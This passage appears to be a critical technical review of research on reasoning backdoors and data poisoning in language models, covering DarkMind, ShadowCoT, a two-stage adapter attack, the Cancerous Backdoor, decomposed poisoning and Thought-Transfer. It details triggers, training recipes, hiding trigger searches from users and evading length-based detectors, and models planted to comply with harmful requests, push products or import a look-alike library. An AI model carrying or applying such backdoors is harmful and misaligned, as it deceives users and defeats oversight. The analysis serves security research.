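Guo and Tourani tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced. For each trigger and dataset, they sampled 100 questions and repeated the test three times. The table gives the average ASRt across the five models for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, with the lowest and highest model scores in brackets. SVAMP, like GSM8K and ASDiv, consists of arithmetic word problems.

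| Dataset | Operator (any wrong answer) | Operand (any wrong answer) | Insertion (attacker's answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.7% (72.0–100%) | 80.3% (68.5–93.6%) | 87.4% (78.3–100%) |
| MATH | 73.7% (50.4–89.3%) | 77.1% (65.5–90.5%) | 70.5% (54.2–95.5%) |
| ASDiv | 81.1% (62.0–98.2%) | 86.0% (77.6–98.4%) | 84.9% (75.8–96.2%) |
| SVAMP | 86.9% (72.5–100%) | 89.2% (79.5–97.9%) | 85.3% (70.5–100%) |
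| AQuA-RAT | 82.2% (71.5–93.7%) | 80.2% (67.5–96.6%) | 48.4% (24.5–69.4%) |

The insertion trigger did far worse on AQuA-RAT than anywhere else. The models usually detected it there, with an average TSR of 92.4%, but they solved too few of the problems, as Llama2 did under BadChain on MATH. Every model's ASRt was 3 to 10 points below its normal accuracy. The operator and operand triggers aren't limited by the model's ability to solve the problem, because for them a failed solution counts as a successful attack.

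The triggers for questions without arithmetic were weaker on average. The common-word trigger produced the attacker's answer on 44.4% of CSQA questions, ranging from 13.4% to 68.5% across models, and on 59.0% of StrategyQA questions. The character trigger averaged 62.7% on Letter, but GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were below 20%, while the other three models were above 84%. Those two models usually recognised the letter but failed to reverse the answer correctly.

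Some results for Llama 3 on MATH don't fit the definitions. Without a backdoor, the model solved 21.8% of problems and got 78.2% wrong. With the operator trigger, where any wrong answer counts as a success for the attack, its ASRt was only 50.4%. Taken literally, this means the attack made the model more accurate. With the insertion trigger, it reached the attacker's answer on 54.2% of triggered questions, far more than the share of problems it normally solved. Both results would make sense if the triggered questions were much easier than the others. In that case, Llama 3 would have got up to 46% of them wrong anyway, and the operator trigger would have made little difference.

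Self-consistency gave no protection. With five solutions per question, average ASRt on the arithmetic datasets rose by 0.1 to 2.4 points. This is expected, because the same instructions govern all five solutions.

### Stating a rule and showing it

Guo and Tourani also compared DarkMind with earlier attacks by putting a trigger phrase in the question. On GSM8K with GPT-4o, DarkMind reached an ASRt of 96%, compared with 10% for BadChain and 3% for the two DecodingTrust attacks. BadChain's developers had reported 97% for the planted step. Guo and Tourani attribute the difference to their using one demonstration instead of the original eight.

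That makes the comparison a poor test of which attack is stronger. DarkMind's instructions state the rule in plain language, while BadChain requires the model to infer it, and one example provides little to go on. The comparison does show that an attacker who controls the instructions gains little from adding demonstrations. Adding one or three backdoored examples to DarkMind changed the results by about 1 percentage point on average for GPT-4o and less than 4 for Llama 3.

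### The cost of a trigger that appears by itself

Nobody has to add a latent trigger to the prompt, but the attacker also loses control over when it appears. Guo and Tourani write that a backdoored assistant answers most questions correctly, but their own results make this doubtful for the common-word trigger.

In one test of this trigger with GPT-4o on CSQA, having the model check its finished reasoning for the trigger greatly reduced false alarms. With the check, there were 13 false alarms and two missed triggers, for a TSR of 86%. Without it, there were 44 false alarms, and TSR fell to 67%. These figures fit a test of 100 questions in which the trigger word appeared in the reasoning about 48 times. If so, GPT-4o without the check changed its answer on 44 of the roughly 52 questions that should have been unaffected.

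The same figures suggest that a user would see a larger drop in accuracy than the one reported. GPT-4o's accuracy on CSQA was 73.0% without a backdoor and 69.6% with one, but the second figure covers only clean questions. If about half of all questions contain the trigger, the model will get most of that half wrong, and its overall accuracy could be at most about 52%. Even for clean questions, the 3.4-point loss looks too small, because 13 false alarms among 52 clean questions should have lowered accuracy by about 18 points. Guo and Tourani define clean samples as those where the trigger stays inactive, so they may have left the false alarms out.

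Their description of the accuracy loss as negligible is wrong in several other cases. Llama 3's clean accuracy fell from 69.0% to 31.9% on Letter with the character trigger, and GPT-3.5's fell from 85.8% to 57.9% on ASDiv with the operand trigger.

An attacker could choose a rarer cue, which would make the assistant more reliable in normal use but harm fewer people. BadChain avoids this trade-off because someone decides when to add the trigger. In a shared assistant with a latent trigger, a user who asks the same question twice may also get one right answer and one wrong one, because the model words its reasoning differently each time.

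Guo and Tourani do address one risk of early exposure. Customised assistants often greet the user with a few sample questions, and a wrong answer to one of these would make a bad first impression. Their selection procedure has the model solve each candidate question several times, lowers the question's score whenever the trigger appears, and keeps the highest-scoring questions. Addition appeared in the working for 4% of the samples chosen this way, compared with 23% of random ones. The procedure protects only the samples, so if 23% is typical of what people ask, a user who asks ten questions has about a 93% chance of encountering the trigger at least once.

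### Staying close to the correct solution

The revised version of *DarkMind* includes a procedure meant to make corrupted reasoning hard to distinguish from correct reasoning. It uses natural-language instructions to prompt the model to compute a distance between two solutions, so that an altered solution can stay close to the original. The formula in these instructions differs from the one in the paper's text, so it is unclear which distance the model should use.

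It is also unclear whether the model computes either distance. A language model can write a plausible number without doing the calculation, and it can ignore the request to calculate distances while following the other instructions. A high ASRt shows only that the answer changed. Similarity between the original and altered solutions would not show that the model calculated a distance, because adding 1 to a number barely changes the text either way. Better evidence would come from comparing the model's stated distances with distances computed by separate software, and from deleting the request to see whether the altered solutions then differ more from the originals.

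In *ShadowCoT*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored the corrupted reasoning of three attacks by perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, with lower scores indicating more natural text. On the open model Mistral-7B, DarkMind averaged 34.4, BadChain 41.9, and their own attack 24.7. This suggests that DarkMind's reasoning reads more smoothly than BadChain's, but the comparison includes no score for normal reasoning, so it doesn't show whether 34.4 would look suspicious.

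It is also somewhat unclear what Zhao and colleagues tested. They describe DarkMind as an attack that manipulates token representations, the internal numbers that stand for pieces of text, but the attack Guo and Tourani published uses only written instructions.

### Hiding the check from the reader

DarkMind has no demonstrations to rearrange, so Guo and Tourani conclude that defences such as Shuffle do not apply. They tried looking for unusually long replies instead. On 100 CSQA questions, the backdoored GPT-4o gave noticeably longer replies than the normal version because it wrote out its search for the trigger before changing the answer.

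They then changed the instructions so that the model hid this search from the user. Replies became about as long as the normal assistant's, while TSR fell from 85.6% to 82.8% and ASRt from 67.2% to 64.5%. A defence that relies on length alone would therefore miss the second version, but this experiment does not rule out defences that read the reasoning. A single test on one dataset also cannot establish Guo and Tourani's broader claim that statistical analysis of tokens and steps is not reliable enough to detect the attack.

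GPT-4o does not write a separate hidden trace as o1 does. If it left the search out of its reply, it had to recognise the trigger while producing the answer, without writing any intermediate steps. That is possible for a single common word. Comparing two complete solutions this way would be much harder, which is another reason to doubt the distance calculation.

A search left out of the reply may also still be visible elsewhere. In an o1 example from the revised version, the summary of the model's thinking names the trigger word. A user who opened the summary might wonder why the model was looking for that word while answering a general-knowledge question.

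### Hidden from the user, readable by the platform

In DarkMind, "latent" refers only to the trigger. The rule itself is written in the assistant's instructions, in language plain enough for the model to follow. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) accordingly describes DarkMind as an attack in which a malicious developer backdoors the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message.

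The word has a different meaning in *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), where it describes reasoning that nobody can read. The attack in that paper targets models that reason in vectors, or lists of numbers, without writing their steps as text. On one logic benchmark, the triggered model's final answers were always wrong, even though each vector taken separately still pointed to the correct answer. A simple classifier could still detect the attack from the first vector. DarkMind, by contrast, needs a model that writes its steps in words, because its cue has to appear among them.

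DarkMind is therefore hard for users to detect, because they see nothing odd in the question and usually cannot see the assistant's instructions. The platform stores those instructions and could search them for rules that change a finished answer. It would not need to know the trigger in advance, because the trigger is written in the rule. Guo and Tourani cite a count of more than three million assistants in the GPT Store. That is too many for people to review, but another language model could check each set of instructions when a developer submits it. An attacker might disguise the rule to get past such a review, but that might also make the rule harder for the assistant's own model to follow.

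Nobody has shown how DarkMind would fare in such a review. Guo and Tourani claim to be the first to expose the vulnerability in a live production system, but they write in their ethics statement that they never built or released a customised GPT for public use. They accessed the commercial models through APIs, so no store reviewer checked the instructions before they reached the model.

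## Reasoning backdoors built into a model's weights

BadChain and DarkMind leave readable text in the prompt, where someone could find it. An attacker who fine-tunes a model can instead store the rule in its weights, which are billions of numbers and contain no readable text to search for. *Unreal Thinking* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that is stored entirely in the weights. ShadowCoT and the Cancerous Backdoor also alter weights, but both need extra code running alongside the model.

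### How training ties a cue to a way of reasoning

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the target text of each training example more likely. To plant a reasoning backdoor, the attacker mixes two kinds of example. Clean examples pair a question with sound steps and the right answer. Triggered examples add a cue to the question and pair it with a corrupted trace and the attacker's answer. If x is the input, y is the whole target text and y_t is its t-th token, training minimises

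L(θ) = − average over all examples of Σ_t log p_θ( y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1} )

This is the ordinary fine-tuning objective, so someone who audited the training code but not the data would find nothing wrong. In the ticket example, the clean traces teach the model to stop at £80, while the triggered traces teach it to add a booking fee. The text just before that point is the same in both, so the model can fit both sets only by making its next step depend on the cue.

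Zhao and colleagues use a variant for ShadowCoT that scores the answer and the steps separately:

L = (loss on the answer) + λ Σ_k w_k × (loss on step k)

The weights λ and w_k let the attacker decide how much the answer and each step count. In the plain objective, a long trace can outweigh a short answer, a problem that Zeng and colleagues had to work around in MirageBackdoor.

The clean examples keep the backdoor inactive when the trigger is absent. The attack by Chang and colleagues makes a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. In one experiment, they kept 80 triggered examples and varied the number of clean ones. With 5,000 clean examples, their DeepSeek and Llama models also complied with 8% to 18% of harmful requests that had no trigger, but with 6,000 they complied with none.

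Chang and colleagues conclude that more clean data separates the two behaviours better. But going from 4,000 to 5,000 examples made false activations slightly more common, so the amount of data may not be what matters. The full set of 6,000 consisted of 5,000 maths problems and 1,000 benign examples from a dataset about harmful requests. If the smaller sets left out those benign examples, the models had little data on harmful requests without the cue.

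### Why a small adapter can carry it

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a user attaches to an existing model. The most common kind, LoRA, leaves each large weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + UV

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices), U and V together contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

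Training an adapter is probably enough because the backdoor teaches the model very little. The model can already make an arithmetic slip or answer a harmful question, and the adapter only has to change when it does so. The experiments fit this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues trained all 7 billion parameters of a model, their attack succeeded 93.1% of the time, compared with 91.3% when they trained 10 million. In one test by Chang and colleagues, a DeepSeek model trained with an adapter complied with 99% of triggered requests, compared with 20% after full fine-tuning on the same data.

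Chang and colleagues imagine an attacker who publishes an adapter as an upgrade, such as one that improves reasoning in some field. The user gets the base model from its real developer, so checking that download won't reveal the backdoor. The adapter contains only numbers, so a scan for malicious code won't find it either. A platform can delete the adapter once someone reports it, but copies may survive on other sites.

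An advantage of adapters is that a cautious user can run the same questions with and without one. Comparing the adapted model's weights with the original's is less useful, because every harmless adapter changes the weights too.

A harmful adapter could look like an upgrade. Chang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 39% to 81%, but the higher figure allows five attempts per problem. With one attempt, accuracy was 51%. Even that gain is doubtful, because the same table lists 50% or 51% for four attacks that work through crafted prompts, so the 39% may be a poor baseline. The other two models lost two to three percentage points with one attempt.

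### ShadowCoT's altered attention heads

ShadowCoT changes a model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. Zhao and colleagues look for heads that focus on the symbols a task depends on, such as mathematical operators or logical connectives. With A for a head's attention pattern and F for a mask that keeps only the links between those symbols and their grammatical neighbours, the score of a head is

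score = average of sum(A × F) on task text ÷ average of sum(A) on general text

They train altered copies of the high-scoring heads and leave the others alone.

The published cut-off of 1.8 for this score is hard to make sense of. In a standard head, the attention from each token adds up to 1, so sum(A) equals the length of the text. The score can exceed the cut-off only if the task texts are nearly twice as long as the general ones. The ranking of heads would still be meaningful, but Zhao and colleagues may have scaled the scores in a way the formula omits.

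Training has three rounds. The model first learns from corrupted solutions. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for wrong solutions that read fluently and do not look suspicious. In the third round, people filter the results and the model trains again on those that remain. The first round takes a lot of labour because it uses more than 12,000 corrupted solutions, over 3,000 of them checked by hand.

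When someone uses the model, a separate program compares the question with a trigger phrase, an ordinary remark about working carefully. If the two are similar enough in meaning, the program swaps in the altered heads. This switch depends on the question, not on the model's reasoning. It is unclear why a long word problem would count as similar to a short trigger phrase just because it contains that phrase.

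The part that does respond to the state of the reasoning is what Zhao and colleagues call reasoning chain pollution. It acts on every token the model writes, in two steps. The first nudges the hidden state h, the list of numbers that the model passes from layer to layer:

h′ = h + ε × sign(gradient of L_mal), with a limit on the size of the change

L_mal measures how unlikely the attacker's answer is. The second step turns the altered state into a bias v(h′) and adds it to the model's scores for possible next tokens:

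new scores = old scores + γ × t × v(h′)

Here γ sets the strength of the bias and t is the number of tokens so far. The bias depends on the current state, so it can favour different words at different points in a solution. It also grows with t, so other things being equal, it is ten times as strong at the 200th token as at the 20th.

Rebuilding ShadowCoT from its April 2025 version would require correcting these formulas. Adding the gradient of L_mal makes the attacker's answer less likely, so the gradient should be subtracted instead. The bias also uses a square matrix that would have about 16.8 million entries for Mistral-7B, but the ablation study lists only 1.2 million parameters for this step. A journal published a later version in 2026.

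The corrupted steps differ from the extra multiplication that BadChain always adds. In one output, a girl has 24 pencils and gives away 5, but the model subtracts 6. In another, the model says Napoleon was born in 1779 and concludes that he was born before the American Revolution, which it dates to 1776. Zhao and colleagues describe such traces as logically coherent, but a reader who checked each line would catch both mistakes.

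### What 94.4% and 88.4% measure

ShadowCoT's attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered questions for which the model's final answer is wrong, whatever that wrong answer is. The headline ASR of 94.4% is the highest single result, for Mistral-7B on AQuA-RAT. The average ASR for the same model across four benchmarks was 88.4%.

The hijacking success rate (HSR) is the share of cases in which a reasoning step differs from the reference solution, so a correct solution that took another route would count as hijacked. The headline HSR of 88.4% matches the ablation study, but Mistral-7B averaged 82.8% in the main results. HSR also rose from 75.6% at the first step to 91.2% at the fifth. The growing bias could explain this rise, but so could the ordinary tendency of one wrong step to cause errors in the next.

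The ShadowCoT paper reports two different attack success rates for Mistral-7B on GSM8K, 77.4% in the main results table and 91.1% in the table comparing it with earlier attacks. If the lower figure is right, ShadowCoT did worse on that benchmark than BadChain (81.2%) and DarkMind (86.5%).

Ordinary mistakes may also inflate the ASR. Zhao and colleagues report that the clean Mistral-7B solved 92.1% of GSM8K problems, which is surprising for such a small model and slightly more than Xiang and colleagues measured for GPT-4. If its real accuracy was much lower, many apparent successes would be ordinary mistakes. However, when Zhao and colleagues trained the attack on other tasks and tested it on GSM8K, 24% to 33% of answers were wrong, including any ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes therefore probably affect no more than about a quarter of the problems, so the attack must account for most of the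 77.4% ASR.

Some triggered answers were wrong even though every step was correct. This happened more often with Llama 2 and a small DeepSeek model, especially on GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues call this shortcutting and treat it as a shallower form of the attack, but MirageBackdoor was designed to produce the same outcome.

### Ablations and defence tests

Zhao and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the attack on Mistral-7B.

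| Version | ASR | HSR | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ShadowCoT | 91.3% | 88.4% | 10 million |
| Without the nudge to the hidden state | 83.5% | 78.9% | 8.5 million |
| Without the bias on the next token | 86.7% | 80.3% | 8.8 million |
| Without either | 78.4% | 73.2% | 7.3 million |
| All attention layers, not selected heads | 85.2% | 80.6% | 65 million |
| LoRA adapter | 87.6% | 82.1% | 80 million |
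| Full fine-tuning | 93.1% | 90.2% | 7 billion |

Most of the attack's effect comes from the altered attention heads, and pollution adds about 13 points. Choosing particular heads also helps, since training all the attention layers changed more parameters and was less effective. But an ordinary LoRA adapter came within four points of the full attack. If it did so without the special code, an attacker who wanted others to download the model would have little reason to prefer ShadowCoT.

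Zhao and colleagues also ran three detectors on 800 triggered inputs. The detectors checked for conflicts between the steps and the answer, answers that changed when the prompt did, and unnatural text. On average, they flagged 11.7% of ShadowCoT's outputs, compared with 32.2% for DarkMind and 42.3% for BadChain. None of them recalculated the steps, though doing so would have exposed the pencil example. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate, and a detector that flagged 12% of all outputs, whether or not they were backdoored, would get nearly the same score on ShadowCoT.

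### Controlling the answer before the reasoning

Chang and colleagues trained their backdoor in two stages because they found that training was unstable when a model learned a harmful answer and a matching trace together. They tested three ordinary chat models: DeepSeek-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

In the first stage, each of 500 triggered examples pairs a harmful request with reasoning that is harmless or argues for refusal, followed by a harmful answer. The trained models complied with 90% to 100% of triggered requests on two benchmarks, although their reasoning still followed the harmless pattern. Zeng and colleagues found a similar mismatch much harder to produce in MirageBackdoor. Their models had to contradict a result they had just worked out, whereas complying with a request after arguing against it involves no calculation.

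The second stage uses 80 examples in which the reasoning supports the harmful answer. Safety-trained models often refuse to write such reasoning, so Chang and colleagues had a model work backwards, writing reasoning for answers that already existed. They kept the candidates with the highest similarity scores to the answer, but these scores do not measure whether the reasoning supports the answer. One of the models they tried sometimes copied parts of the answer into the reasoning, which gave it the best average score.

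After the second stage, the planted reasoning pattern appeared in 98% to 100% of triggered outputs, up from zero. Compliance barely changed, remaining at 90% to 100% with the trigger and at or below 3% without it. Chang and colleagues detected the pattern by searching for keywords from the training template, so the high rate shows only that the models reproduced the template. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judged whether the answers were harmful.

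The first stage thus provides all of the control over the answer, and the second changes only the visible reasoning. The second stage may not help an attacker. After stage one, the reasoning supports refusal, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning may let the answer through. After stage two, the reasoning agrees with the answer, which would defeat a consistency check, but the reasoning is now openly harmful and easier for the same monitor to flag.

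The harmful answer doesn't seem to depend on the planted reasoning either. In one variant that mixed harmful and harmless reasoning, Qwen showed the planted pattern in only 13% of outputs but complied with 68% of requests.

A single round of training on the second-stage data produced high compliance with the trigger, but also compliance of 13% to 54% without it. This favours two stages, but the two-stage models also learned from the 500 first-stage examples, and Chang and colleagues did not test a single round on all the data. It is also unclear whether the second stage included clean examples, because their formula lists only the 80 triggered ones, but they describe a mixture in a later experiment.

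The researchers could remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger. Further fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about safety cut compliance with triggered requests to 1% or less. It also raised the share of harmless requests that the models refused, from 15% to 34% for DeepSeek and from 14% to 22% for Llama. They devised both the attack and the remedy, and had not designed the attack to withstand retraining.

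### A counter that moves the model through stages

The Cancerous Backdoor delays its worst effects, so a short test of the model may miss them. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* gives each of the backdoor's four stages a target behaviour. The second stage is weak reasoning, and reasoning counts as weak if it leaves out a necessary step. The triggers are eight harmless remarks that a student might add to a question.

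A separate program, the stage controller, makes the model appear to deteriorate. It counts how many distinct triggers have appeared and adds one of four invisible tokens to the input. Fine-tuning has taught the model to respond to each token with one of the four behaviours. One or two triggers select the first behaviour, three or four the second, five or six the third, and seven or eight the last.

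The published procedure adds an invisible token only when a request contains a trigger that the controller has not counted before. Read literally, this means that the worst stage would last for two requests, and after the eighth trigger the model would always behave normally. The developers may have meant any trigger to activate the current stage, but the procedure does not do that.

They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,800 examples per task. A third were clean, and the rest covered the four stages equally. The third-stage examples, like those of Thought-Transfer, corrupt the reasoning but keep the right answer. In one, the reasoning includes the false step that Max is not a "vumpus" (an invented category), then continues as if he were one. The false step doesn't affect the later ones, so the answer stays correct. The first-stage examples contain deliberate spelling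 mistakes, so even the harmless stage could leave a small clue.

The developers graded every output by hand, judging the reasoning and the answer separately. An output counted as a success only if both matched the target for its stage. The table gives the average over the three models.

| Target behaviour | EntailmentBank (science reasoning) | PrOntoQA (artificial logic) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
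| Sound reasoning, right answer | 91.1% | 99.5% | 85.6% |
| Weak reasoning, right answer | 75.6% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Incorrect reasoning, right answer | 77.8% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Incorrect reasoning, wrong answer | 96.7% | 99.0% | 92.2% |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 30 outputs per model and stage on EntailmentBank and GSM8K, and 70 on PrOntoQA. With 30 outputs, a measured rate of 83% is compatible with a true rate of about 66% to 93%. Classifying reasoning as sound or weak also takes judgement, since a competent solution often skips a step.

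The GSM8K questions may have been unusually easy for these models. None of the three gave a wrong answer in the first three stages, but Chang and colleagues found that an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models used here, gets about one GSM8K problem in nine wrong. Perfect scores are therefore unlikely unless the developers chose problems that the models could already solve.

Removing the invisible tokens cut the success rate at the final stage on EntailmentBank from 96.7% to 1.1%. The weights hold only the four separate behaviours, and the progression between them depends on the controller. Five existing defences, including Critical-CoT, which trains a model to question its steps, left at least 60% of the corrupted behaviour in place at each stage, though defence results were reported for only one model and one task.

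### Access, cost and outside tests

| | ShadowCoT | Two-stage attack (Chang and colleagues) | Cancerous Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights and the code that runs the model | An adapter that the victim attaches | Fine-tuning and the code that prepares inputs |
| Training data | Over 12,000 corrupted solutions | 500 triggered examples, 80 of them reused with new reasoning, and 6,000 clean ones | 1,800 examples per task |
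| Hardware or adapter size | Four RTX 3090 graphics cards | Rank-16 adapter | Four V100 cards, rank-32 adapter |
| Clean accuracy | 0.3 points lower on average | GSM8K: 12 points higher to 3 lower, with one attempt | Described as consistently high |

The two-stage attack requires the fewest resources and is the most realistic threat to people who download models. The other two attacks need extra code when the model runs, to swap in ShadowCoT's altered heads or supply the Cancerous Backdoor's invisible tokens. Someone who loaded only the weights into their own software would probably get a working model with a dormant backdoor. The attacker would therefore have to distribute the extra code as well, and a reviewer could read it. An attacker with that much access could also do simpler things, such as altering the user's question.

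ShadowCoT has had at least one outside test. The Cancerous Backdoor paper tests it on newer Llama and Qwen models and reports success rates of 85.0% to 97.5% on two reasoning tasks. This supports the claim that the attack works beyond the original models. But the paper uses ShadowCoT as a rival to its own method, and Zhao and colleagues had withheld their triggers and trained models, so it is hard to know how closely the rebuilt version matched the original. The results for the two-stage attack and the Cancerous Backdoor come from their own developers. Other researchers can check both, because Chang and colleagues have published their code and trained models, and the Cancerous Backdoor paper provides its code and result files.

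## Poisoned training traces that keep the answers correct

In ShadowCoT and the two-stage attack, the attacker trains the model. An attacker can also publish training data and wait for somebody else to use it. Developers often turn an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on a public collection of examples, each with a question, a long trace and an answer. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun et al., 2026) lists six popular collections on Hugging Face. The most popular, OpenThoughts-114k, had 76,000 downloads a month. A single trace can be thousands of tokens long, so few users are likely to read much of what they download.

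### What the builders of these collections check

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, used DeepSeek-R1 to write reasoning traces for 114,000 questions. They compared maths answers with known solutions, ran programs against tests, and dropped any trace that ended in a wrong answer. These checks don't cover the reasoning steps. For a later collection of 1.2 million examples, they skipped answer filtering because no filter they tried did better than training on everything.

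Flawed traces can also give a model most of the benefit of correct ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,618 correct traces, which raised its average score on four maths benchmarks from 56.7% to 66.3%. The same number of traces with wrong answers still raised it to 63.1%. When they replaced 70% of the digits in the correct traces with random ones, the model scored 62.0%. Shuffling all the steps removed the gain, so the order of the steps apparently matters more than whether their content is correct. A developer can therefore learn little from a higher benchmark score about whether the individual steps were sound.

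### A chain of false equivalences

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, tried to exploit this in September 2025. Their attack leaves questions and answers alone and changes only the traces. It adds no trigger phrase, because the trigger is a particular problem, however the user words it. In their main experiment, four problems ask for the remainder when a product is divided by 1,000:

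- the factorial x!, or 1 × 2 × … × x
- the first x Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, …)
- the first x Lucas numbers (1, 3, 4, 7, 11, …)
- the first x Mersenne numbers (1, 3, 7, 15, …, each one less than a power of 2)

In one group of poisoned examples, the trace starts on the factorial problem, then includes a claim that factorials correspond to Fibonacci numbers and solves the Fibonacci problem instead. The final answer is still correct for the factorial problem. A second group links Fibonacci to Lucas numbers, and a third links Lucas to Mersenne numbers. No example links factorials directly to Mersenne numbers, so the model has to combine the links from all three groups to get from one to the other. Foerster and colleagues call this decomposed poison.

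In one recorded output, the trained model had to find the remainder for 59!. Its reasoning trace began correctly by counting 13 factors of 10, which is enough to show that the remainder is 0. The model then connected factorials to Fibonacci numbers, and Fibonacci numbers to Lucas numbers, which it defined with the Mersenne formula. The correct remainder for the Mersenne problem is 125, so an answer that followed the trace to the end should have been wrong. But in the answer section, the model returned to 59!, counted the zeros again and gave the correct remainder.

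The researchers describe the fragments as harmless on their own, which fits one of their illustrations better than it fits the experiment. The illustration uses three security tips: choose a strong password you can remember, keep important notes where you can find them, and email yourself critical information. Each sounds reasonable, but together they can lead someone to store one reused password in plain text. The fragments tested in the experiment, however, each contain a false claim about numbers that a mathematically literate reader would reject.

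### Diverted traces and diverted answers

Foerster and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones and used them to train an adapter for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tested each problem with 100 values of x that were not in the training data. They counted a trace as diverted only if it ended on a different problem, and an answer as diverted only if it was recognisably about a different problem.

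| Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Traces diverted | Answers diverted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.9% | 0% | 0% | 73.0% |
| 60 | 5.7% | 10.25% | 3.25% | 67.0% |
| 120 | 10.7% | 30.75% | 4.5% | 66.0% |
| 150 | 13.0% | 58.0% | 11.75% | 67.5% |
| 210 | 17.4% | 63.75% | 14.0% | 68.0% |

A quarter of the tests used the Mersenne problem, which had no onward link. With 210 poisoned examples, between 70% and 83% of traces for the other three problems moved forward along the chain, nearly all by one link. Moves of two links never exceeded 9 in 100 for any problem at any dose, and the full move from factorials to Mersenne numbers happened in 3 of 100 tests at one dose and in none at the others. The model learned each false equivalence but rarely combined them, so the decomposition mostly failed even within the trace.

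Two sets of programming problems gave similar results. With 210 poisoned examples, 41.25% of traces on one set and 35.75% on the other ended on the wrong problem, but only 9.25% and 8.25% of answers did.

The share of correct answers fell by only 5 points as diverted traces rose from none to 63.75%. Some of that stability comes from the choice of problems. From x = 15 onwards, the factorial and the product of Fibonacci numbers both leave a remainder of 0, so a model that solves the wrong one still gets the right number. The other links change the result, because no Lucas number is a multiple of 5 and every Mersenne number is odd. The count of diverted answers is unaffected, because it depends on which problem the answer discusses.

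### Self-correction, or an answer that ignores the trace

Foerster and colleagues offer two reasons why the answers stayed correct. One is that the model notices the inconsistency while reasoning and corrects itself. In 17 of 680 traces, they found the model openly debating the mismatch. In the one they describe in detail, the model wavered between factorials and Fibonacci numbers, suggested that the question might be a bad translation from Chinese, and then solved the wrong problem. In other traces, the model either mentioned a false link without following it or returned to the original problem.

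These recoveries can't explain the gap between diverted traces and diverted answers, because a trace that corrects itself ends on the original problem and isn't counted as diverted. In the 63.75% that were counted, self-correction had failed or never happened, yet most of the answers were still correct.

The other reason is that the answer does not depend much on the trace. Cases like 59! are evidence of this, and so is the effect of the special markers that tell the model to start thinking or answering. Some outputs contained extra markers by mistake, and the reasoning tended to switch problems at each one. Foerster and colleagues infer that the model had associated the false links with the thinking marker and normal reasoning with the answer marker.

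They tested this by adding their own marker, a short string of random characters, where the diverted reasoning began. When they also put the marker at the start of the answer, diverted answers rose from 14% to 19.25% with 210 poisoned examples, and from 4.5% to 8.25% with 120. This supports the idea that markers act as switches, but the effect is smaller than they suggest. They report an increase of up to 165% in diverted answers, although that figure matches 8.25% divided by the 5% they got with no markers, which is an increase of 65%.

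In another variant, which may be more informative, Foerster and colleagues changed the training answers as well as the traces for the link from Lucas to Mersenne numbers. Diverted answers then reached 84% for that problem but stayed at about 14% for the other two, whose training answers were still correct. The simplest reading is that the model learned what the examples showed. In the original data, every corrupted trace came before a correct answer, so training rewarded the model for ignoring the corruption. The researchers acknowledge that this is perhaps to be expected, but they describe the result as an "emergent form of backdoor robustness". If the poisoned data taught the model to disregard the trace, the experiment is only weak evidence that reasoning models resist corrupted reasoning in general.

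Other experiments also show that a model can learn to answer well after a bad trace. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), small models trained from scratch on traces unrelated to their problems solved about as many problems as models trained on correct traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on incorrect traces with correct answers even outperformed models fine-tuned on correct traces.

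This was easier than MirageBackdoor, which required the model to produce a wrong answer after a sound trace, because here the model could work out the correct answer from the question anyway.

### Advertisements inside chemistry solutions

Like the decomposed attack, Thought-Transfer (January 2026) changes only traces, but it targets questions that are not in the training set. Chaudhari and colleagues assume an attacker who uploads a collection of traces and knows nothing about the model later trained on it.

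The attacker has a language model answer questions on the target topic with a built-in bias, such as recommending one company's product. Another model then blends each biased trace into the trace of an unrelated training example, which Chaudhari and colleagues call a carrier. In one carrier, the question is which of three compounds works best in a chemical reaction, and the correct answer is the iodide. The altered trace compares the careful choice of reagents with protecting sensitive research data online, then returns to the chemistry, and its final answer is still the iodide. A model trained on ten such traces recommends NordVPN, a commercial privacy service, when a user asks about online privacy.

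Most of the experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and s1K, a collection of 1,000 examples. An attack succeeded if the model's response to a question on the target topic contained the biased content.

| Planted behaviour | Carriers | Poisoned examples | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a fictional chemistry textbook | Chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 79.0% |
| Says that only benzene-like molecules are aromatic | Chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 43.0% |
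| Recommends NordVPN | Chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 69.0% |
| Says that a VPN gives complete anonymity | Chemistry | 10 of 1,000 | 22.0% |
| Imports an unverified library in web-scraping code | Mixed programming tasks | 200 of 20,000 | 98.0% |

The library's name differs by one character from a real library's, so an attacker could publish malicious code under that name and wait for people to install it.

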